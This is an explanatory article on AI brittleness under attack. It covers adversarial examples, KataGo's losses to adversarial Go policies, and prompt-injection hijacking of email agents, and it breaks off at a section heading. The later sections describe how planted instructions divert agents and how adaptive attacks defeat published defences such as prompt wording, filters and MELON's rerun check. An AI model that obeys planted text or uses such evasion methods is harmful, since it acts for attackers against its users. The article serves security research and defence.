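# Brittleness of AI systems facing adversaries and competitors

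## What brittleness is and how it is measured

An AI system is brittle if it performs well on inputs like those its developers built and tested it on, but much worse on inputs that differ. The difference may be accidental, as when a camera meets weather that was rare in its training data, or deliberate, as when someone searches for inputs that break the system. Robustness is the degree to which performance holds up under changed conditions or deliberate attack. A system can be robust to one kind of change and brittle to another. For example, a speech recogniser may cope well with traffic noise but fail on an unfamiliar accent.

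One simple measure of robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones. A system that completes 80% of its tasks as first worded and 60% after a rewording scores 0.75. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most lost little accuracy under simulated technical faults, such as a tool timing out, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from software.

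### Error, shift and attack

Systems make mistakes for different reasons, and a test score predicts some kinds of mistake better than others. Ordinary errors occur under the conditions a system's developers planned for, and they are not a sign of brittleness. A spam filter that misjudges one email in a hundred during testing will misjudge about one in a hundred in the inbox, if the emails there resemble those in the test.

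Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Under distribution shift, a test score is a poor guide to how the system will perform. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) gives a mild example, in which nobody was trying to trick the models. The experiment changed the surface wording of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. According to the paper, the models had partly memorised the exam, so some of the original score reflected familiarity with the wording.

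In a deliberate attack, an opponent chooses the input, so how rarely a harmful input occurs in ordinary use no longer matters. People who study attacks therefore separate average-case performance (how well a system does on typical inputs) from worst-case performance (how well it does on the inputs most harmful to it). A message that fools a spam filter but turns up once in a billion emails barely affects the filter's average performance, yet a spammer who discovers it can send that message every time. Distribution shift and attacks can overlap. A misspelled word is a shift in the filter's input, and it is also an attack if someone chose the misspelling after seeing that it worked.

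### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2018

The modern study of such attacks began with classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input. An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel, combines these numbers using millions of parameters ("weights") learned in training to compute a score for each possible label, and picks the label with the highest score. In 2013 and 2014, groups led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that small, carefully chosen changes to an input could make a trained classifier mislabel it. In the photographs Szegedy's group altered, the changes were too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

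The method uses a calculation from training called the gradient. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the classifier's error. An attacker uses the same calculation to find the direction in which to change each pixel of the picture to increase the error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. A simple example illustrates it. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum over 10,000 pixels, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, each pixel adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together they add 1. If the shifts had random directions instead, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about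 0.01. This classifier would therefore seem robust when tested with random noise, even though an attacker could break it with changes of the same size. Real networks are not simple sums, but they behave enough like sums under small changes to the input for the same attack to work.

Researchers then proposed defences, most of which failed. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye showed that a number of newer defences had only scrambled the gradient, which makes adversarial examples harder to compute but does not remove them. Training the classifier on adversarial examples, with fresh ones computed against it as it learns, has partly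 worked. However, it protects only against the kinds of change that appeared in training.

### What an average conceals

The gap between typical and worst performance has become easy to see in large language models, since a model that can help prove theorems may still miscount coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November 2026, measures this gap with 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Because the seeds were selected this way, the exam's scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

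On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score credits a model with a family of four questions only if it answers each question correctly on all four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The top five averaged 85.8% on that score, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. When Kelly and colleagues used a looser family score that forgives failed tries, the top five all reached 100%. These models could therefore do every kind of task in the exam, but they failed at least once in about one family in seven.

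Faisal puts the human raters at 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The exam is better for measuring how far each model falls short of its own ability than for comparing models with people.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would get sixteen out of sixteen about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors are concentrated in a few families of questions, and it rarely fails on the rest. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

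Faults that appear only occasionally are easy to miss in testing. A model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time will still answer it correctly five times in a row about 77% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the problem that a model can pass a few runs and still have a real chance of failing the next one.

### Trying again

An attacker who can retry freely can exploit even a small chance of failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. For example, a filter that stops 99% of attacks has p = 1%. The chance that it stops all of 300 attempts is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

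Real attempts are not independent, and the true figure can fall on either side of 95%.

The success rate after repeated attempts is lower when targets differ. Suppose the 1% is an average over ten targets, where attacks succeed 10% of the time on one and never on the other nine. After 300 attempts on each, an attack has almost certainly succeeded on the weak target, so the average success rate is about 10%. As long as the single-attempt average stays at 1%, unequal odds can only lower the result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from 159 harmful requests used to test jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own safety rules. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the requests, that chance shrank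 far more slowly for most models, because a few requests had tiny odds of success. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, had no such requests, and its average shrank faster.

A smaller test shows that the correction can be large. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested five malicious tasks on an agent running a 2024 model. Going from one attempt to 25 raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the rate would have risen to practically 100%. A defender who notices the failed attempts and locks the attacker out lowers the success rate further.

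Learning, by contrast, reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point after every failure, about 165 attempts give the same chance of at least one success as 300 attempts without learning. Something like this may have happened in a red-teaming contest, where people or programs attack a system with permission in order to test it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest. Its 464 participants attempted agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection): diverting an agent by planting instructions in material it reads while doing a task for someone else. Against several models, successes came noticeably faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and were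 reusing it.

The same contest shows why an "attack success rate" is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, was the most robust of the 13 in the contest, and only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attacks on it succeeded. Yet participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 test scenarios (35%). For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, and participants beat it at least once in every scenario. The share of attacks that succeed makes a developer's model look better, but someone deciding whether to trust an agent with email would probably want the share of scenarios in which it was beaten.

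### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and what the attacker knows

A tester takes a fixed attack from a list of known attacks and runs it unchanged against every system. An attacker designs or adjusts an adaptive attack for the particular defence it faces, usually in a loop. The attacker, who may be a person or a program, tries some inputs, sees how the system responds, revises the most promising ones and repeats the process.

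The two kinds of test can produce opposite results for the same defence. Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the success rate rose above 90%. The original tests had shown that the defences stopped certain known attacks, which readers could easily take as evidence that they stopped attacks in general. Even when a strong adaptive test fails to break a defence, that doesn't prove that no successful attack exists.

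How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who has the model's weights, its trained parameters, can compute gradients directly, as in the work on adversarial examples, and can test attacks in private for as long as they like. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its weights are available to download and run. An attacker who can only send queries has to learn from the responses. These sometimes include numerical scores, which help a good deal because they show whether a failed attempt was close.

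An attacker with no access to the target system has to build the attack on a different system and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works unchanged on the target. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks across the models in their contest. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus. The comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus, and participants could carry ideas from one model to the next during the contest, which may have inflated the rates. Still, the result suggests that competing developers' models share weaknesses, and that an attack that beats the strongest model is likely to be useful against the rest.

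Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance works only until someone leaks or publishes the details.

### Predictable failures

A failure is predictable if it recurs, has a known trigger, and a person could describe it before it happens. Recurrence is the easiest of these to establish. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 short commonsense puzzles, includes three that all eight Claude and GPT models tested missed on every run. Finding the trigger is harder. Some *BrainBench* categories contain both a question that every model always failed and one that every model always solved, so the category alone would not have been enough to predict the result.

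Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They therefore run each task several times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 for a task the agent always or never completes, and 0 for a task it completes half the time.

Giving a full score for reliable failure makes sense in ordinary engineering, because people can plan around a fault they know about. But Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study. An attacker can exploit random failures only by trying repeatedly, whereas a recurring failure with a known trigger gives them a method they can reuse and share with other attackers. Developers also have the best chance of fixing this kind of fault, so much depends on who finds it first and what they do next.

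Adversaries, meaning attackers or enemy forces, look for faults in a system. Rivals, meaning competing developers, can affect whether anyone has time to repair those faults, especially in a race, where developers or states gain from being ahead and can move faster by spending less on safety. A fault in a rival's or an adversary's system can do as much harm as a fault in one's own.

A full account of a failure covers what failed, who could exploit it, whether anyone repaired it, and what part, if any, competition played. The last is usually the hardest to establish. A developer in a race may put off a repair because it would take time, but developers also leave faults alone because they have not noticed them or because no repair is known, and outsiders may not be able to tell these reasons apart.

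## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Outsiders can answer most of these questions for Go programs, because anyone can download KataGo, the strongest open program, and its training history and the attacks on it are public. KataGo plays better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a far weaker program that beat it almost every time. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began working on a fix in December 2022, but new attackers overcame it.

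In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A connected group of stones comes off the board once the opponent has filled all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may pass a turn, and two passes in a row end the game.

### How KataGo learns and plays

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The search uses both to look ahead. It follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position and adds the result to its search tree. Each pass through this process is a "visit", so the number of visits per move measures how much KataGo searches.

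At every position along the way, the search picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, and P is the probability the policy gives the move. The number of visits to the move is n, the total for all moves from that position is N, and c is a constant. If a move has few visits and the policy gives it a high probability, the second term is large, so the search tries it. As its visits increase, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q. KataGo then usually plays the move with the most visits. Search can therefore correct an error in the network's evaluation, but only if it follows the right sequence of moves far enough to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

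KataGo learned by self-play, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. It played games against itself, then trained the policy to imitate the moves chosen by search, which were better than the policy's first choices. It also trained the value to predict who won. The improved network then played the next batch of games. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimated that its network played like a weak professional without search, and that it passed the best humans at around 128 visits per move.

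### Exploitability

The value of a game is what a player earns when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than that an opponent can earn by playing the best response, meaning whatever does best against that strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats them every time. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, because paper wins 40% of rounds against them and loses 30%. Playing all three equally often lowers exploitability to 0.

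Nobody can compute a best response in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent that does well against a program gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often. Two perfect players would each average 0, while an opponent that wins 97% of its games against a program averages 0.94. That program's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

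There was some reason to expect self-play to keep this number low. Each version of the network trains against an opponent that gains from its mistakes, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play can cycle through strategies in games like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But one group of researchers had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become less cyclical as the players get stronger.

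### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained their attackers much as Wu had trained KataGo, except that the opponent was always a frozen copy of KataGo. An attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than to play like it. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's own network to generate KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run the network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but not access to the weights.

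An attacker that began training against full-strength KataGo would lose every game and learn slowly. The attackers therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved to a stronger version or one with more search whenever their win rate passed a threshold.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, the stones stayed on the board and the territory around them did not count for KataGo, so KataGo lost.

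Wang and colleagues dispute the objection that this was a technicality and that KataGo passed because it was following human convention. They say they had switched off its features for human-style play, and that it had trained under these same rules. The trick works only against a program that searches very little, and a hard-coded ban on early passing stopped it in all 1,000 test games. But the ban created a new weakness, and another attacker learned to exploit it by setting up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. The right choice there is to pass, which the patched program could not do.

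Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found the cyclic attack, which is harder to dismiss than the earlier one. The attacker gets KataGo to build a long chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside, fills the chain's last liberties and captures the whole chain. A human player could easily prevent this by capturing the small group first. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

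This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. Against the unpatched program, it won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so extra search is not much of a remedy. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. An earlier version that had used 7.6% already won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

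### Who beats whom

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this circular pattern (non-transitivity) because it distinguishes an exploit from stronger play. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat the amateurs.

The circle also makes ratings unreliable, because they assume that whoever beats strong players is strong. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 online essay, one of the attack's creators pointed out that a 3.5% win rate against the world's top human would put a player among the best 250 in the world. The attacker won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, yet that creator, a self-described weak amateur, could beat the attacker.

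The attacker won that 3.5% of games without any training against ELF OpenGo, and it won 6.1% against a third program, Leela Zero. These rates are low, but in both matches the attacker's search was predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. People were much better at transferring the method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games, and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

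Finding this fault took a research group with a lot of hardware, but a strong amateur could use it after reading about it. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the fault.

### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo is an open project that trains on computing time donated by volunteers, and nothing suggests that competition with other developers delayed the repair. Since December 2022, Wu has started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is already under way. The share of these games later rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. He kept it low so that KataGo would stay strong in ordinary games.

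The repair reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then retrained that attacker against the repaired program, and it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the same attack. The retraining used 8% as much compute as the defence. It took the equivalent of about 1,450 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly 18,400 for KataGo between the start of the repair and May 2024.

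They also beat the December 2023 network with a different attack, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a spot where it needs to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. That rule rarely changes the best move in normal play, so the network had probably trained on few games in which ignoring it did much harm. Wu also added positions from this attack to the training.

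For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training, a far larger share than Wu had used. With a modest amount of search, each version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. To test KataGo against an unfamiliar attacker, they trained a new one from an early starting point. The new attacker, which also used a ring, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its training took under 5% of the compute used to train the program it beat.

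The training against attackers seems to have made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 version of KataGo that it started from won 66% of the games between them at 4,096 visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained from scratch by self-play. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone crosses the board layer by layer, whereas a vision transformer can compare distant points directly. At 65,536 visits the new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic attacker. This test is weaker than the others, because the new program had much less training than KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the program as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits, and the attacker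 used more than four times as much total compute as the program did.

A network combining the two designs has done better, though in an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had the original attacker play 720 games against each of two networks, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of its games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one with some transformer layers. Nobody trained a fresh attacker against the mixed network, so the 24% doesn't show how it would fare against one, just as the 0% didn't for Wu's repair.

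### What the repairs gained

The table gives win rates for cyclic attackers from Tseng and colleagues' experiments, along with three results they carried over from Wang and colleagues. Each attacker's compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from. (The original attacker's share is 10% here and not 14% because of a later, higher estimate of what KataGo's own training had used.)

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the program's |
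|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, before the repair | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
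| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |

Training against attacks did help. Before it, an attacker could win 72% of games against a defender using ten million visits, while none of the later attackers in the table did that well even against 65,536 visits. The win rate of the new attacker from the nine-round experiment fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. A defender with spare computing power can now gain some protection by searching more, which was barely true in 2022.

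It is less clear that KataGo improved steadily. The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 one, even though it had trained on attack positions for longer. The two networks faced different attackers, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the result depends a good deal on which variant an attacker happens to find.

Tseng and colleagues also define a system as "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over, without hindsight, and reliably get a much better result. None of the repaired programs meets this standard, since an amateur could take over and capture the stones inside the ring.

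In the nine-round experiment, training attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training defenders to resist known ones. Tseng and colleagues infer that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, if someone finds a faster way to generate them. Until then, whoever adapts last has the advantage. The same might be true in war, where an army could repaint its trucks after the other side has retrained its drones.

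### Current networks

Newly trained attacks appear to have been published only against KataGo networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo's training has continued since then. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers. Later networks may handle rings better, but new attackers beat every earlier repair, so it would be surprising if more of the same training had fixed the weakness.

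A match in July 2026 is a better guide to KataGo's ordinary strength. After months of preparation, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one while receiving a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Pelrine had given an earlier version a nine-stone handicap. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes Shin as saying before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the deciding game with quiet territorial play, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and he does not seem to have tried a cyclic attack.

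### Why rings?

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. To judge whether a group will survive, the network has to count its liberties, and a convolutional network can do this by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, the total at one stone might be three, for the liberties to its east, and the total at the next stone would be four because it has one liberty of its own. The method works if the chain of stones branches like a tree. If the chain closes into a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times and would judge a ring of doomed stones to be safe.

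Some evidence supports him. When Wu edited problem positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently went away. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo badly misjudged positions with such rings. Counting correctly around a ring takes a more complicated method, and training did little to teach the network one because large, vulnerable rings appear, by his estimate, in fewer than one game in a thousand.

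The vision transformer's defeat counts against the part of this theory that blames convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that only plays against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, because both sides share the same judgement. For example, it won't learn what happens to a ring if neither side builds one. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reviews similar doubts about other games, including an argument that programs of this type can become champions without learning perfect play.

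However, Ju and colleagues' networks learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games from ring positions. Neither convolution nor self-play seems necessary for the flaw. All these programs do seem to have trained on games with hardly any large rings, so this looks like an ordinary case of distribution shift that an opponent can bring about at will.

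The rarity of rings in training cannot fully explain the losses, because the repaired networks had trained on many rings and still lost. Rings vary in size, number of liberties and what they enclose. The networks apparently learn to handle the kinds they trained on but do not generalize to others, even though the differences are minor to a human.

### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it looked like an easy place to build a robust system. KataGo is far stronger than any human, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and all its training games are competitive. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* in 2024 that if the problem is hard to solve in Go, similar faults in chatbots are unlikely to be patched soon. The results of adaptive attacks on language-model defences have so far been consistent with that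 forecast. In the same article, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

The Go results show that a system can be better than every human on average and still lose reliably to an opponent that a novice could beat. One example can't establish how common such faults are in other systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

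Go was also an easy setting for the attackers, who had a frozen copy of the program and could play about a million training games against it in private, each ending in a clear win or loss. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for repeated attacks, block the attackers and change the model in the meantime. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update during an attack but did not test them. If the model is open-weight, the company cannot monitor or change an attacker's private copy, so the attacker has everything Wang and colleagues had, plus the weights.

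Other games give mixed evidence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment in the fighting game Street Fighter, where a new opponent was trained to beat a player whose own training had stopped. Players that had trained against opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but existing methods struggled to produce a player without exploitable habits. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that self-play programs for poker and other games did badly when an adversary removed some of their options at important moments. This is weaker evidence of brittleness, because the adversary could change what the programs were allowed to do, whereas KataGo's attackers only made legal moves.

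In the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by contrast, self-play seems to have made a program harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents specifically to beat the self-play program Solly at different stages of its training. They earned about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. This shows only that Solly became harder for those particular opponents to exploit. Their winnings give a lower bound on its exploitability, and KataGo would have looked safe by the same reasoning before 2022.

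Changing how self-play works may help more than adding examples to it. *GARIP* (2026) tests a method that ties the learning program to a running average of its own past strategies, which discourages it from cycling through strategies as it adapts to its latest opponent. In one comparison, freshly trained opponents won 43% of games against a program trained with this method, compared with 52% and 87% against programs trained with two other methods of the same general type. The tests used small games and programs without KataGo's kind of search. At a larger scale, a method that aims directly at an unexploitable strategy has produced a strong program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a tree of possible games about 10^175 times larger than Go's. Nobody seems to have trained a Go program of KataGo's strength this way, so it is unknown whether such a program would still misjudge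 a ring of stones.

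## AI agents hijacked by text they read

An AI agent that manages someone's email can receive any text from anyone who knows the address, whereas KataGo's opponents can only place a stone or pass. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the morning's messages, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. If the agent follows it, the sender has hijacked the agent without a password or access to the user's computer.

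### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model, often called the harness, builds one long sequence of tokens from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails, files or web pages the agent has opened. The model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The harness carries out any commands in the model's output, such as searching the inbox or sending a message.

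Developers label the parts of a model's input by source and train the model to give the user's request priority over anything in a document. But the labels are just more tokens, and training makes the model likely to follow this priority without guaranteeing it. Developers also cannot stop documents from influencing the model, because a summary of an email has to depend on what the email says.

Databases had a similar weakness, known as SQL injection after the language programs use to query them. An attacker could type a command into a web form that asked for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers now send their own command separately from the surname, so the database never treats the surname as a command.

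In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), judges that language models may never get a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. He reasons that a model only predicts the next token, so it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a defence to enforce. Existing defences try to add that distinction from outside.

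In security, a "confused deputy" is a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions can trick into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The practical advice is to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to limit how often they do and how much harm they can cause. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk probably shouldn't use a language model for the job.

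Limiting the harm mostly means limiting the agent's permissions. David C recommends that an agent reading text from some person should have no more power than that person has. An agent that reads email from strangers would then be unable to open private files or send messages. But people want an email assistant largely because it can do these things, so following the rule would make it much less useful.

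A less drastic option is to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a design in 2025 that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes out the steps to take. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only fill in blanks in the plan, such as a date or an address. Conventional software tracks where each value came from and can block actions such as sending a private file to an address that a stranger supplied. This works well if the steps are known in advance, but is much less useful when someone asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, because the plan then has to come from the email.

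NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* also favours controls outside the model, which don't depend on the model recognising an attack. The company's red team spent six months attacking agents and routinely got past both safety instructions in the prompt and second models acting as judges. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can use an agent, isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, blocking network connections by default and keeping passwords out of the agent's reach.

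### Twelve defences, retested

Much of the published research has tried to make attacks less likely to succeed, and the reported results were excellent. Those results did not hold up against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks of October 2025. The table shows the outcome for each of the 12 defences tested. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaking, and the rest deal at least partly with planted instructions.

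| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Wording of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Wording of the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Wording of the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Above 90% each |
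| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as about 1%. Both defences draw the model's attention to the user's task, which helps little if the planted text is written to look like part of that task. Nasr and colleagues found that much the same attacks worked on models with defences of this type as on models without them.

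MetaSecAlign's fixed-attack score was 2%. Its developers had trained it on attacks prepared beforehand, and the training did not carry over to new ones. Similarly, training KataGo on some rings of stones did not protect it from others.

The filters are small classifiers that inspect text before or after the main model processes it. Many successful attacks contained nothing that looked harmful out of context, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

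The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent still takes the same actions, the text it read must have prompted them. An attacker can defeat this check with text that affects only the real run. Automated attackers found such text in 76% of cases without knowing that the check existed.

These percentages don't estimate how often a criminal would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how hard it was. They set no tight limit on computing power, and when attacking the filters they gave the attacker each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They also think filters are worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers.

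The results undermine how developers had been testing their defences, especially where they had designed a defence with the list of test attacks in mind. CAISI had encountered the limits of such lists in January 2025. The strongest known attack hijacked an agent running an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, which looked like a clear improvement on the previous version. Red-teamers then wrote attacks specifically for the new model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. These attacks were developed in a simulated office but also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setup.

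Human attackers succeeded in some cases where automated attacks failed. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in their contest collectively succeeded every time.

### The Gray Swan contest

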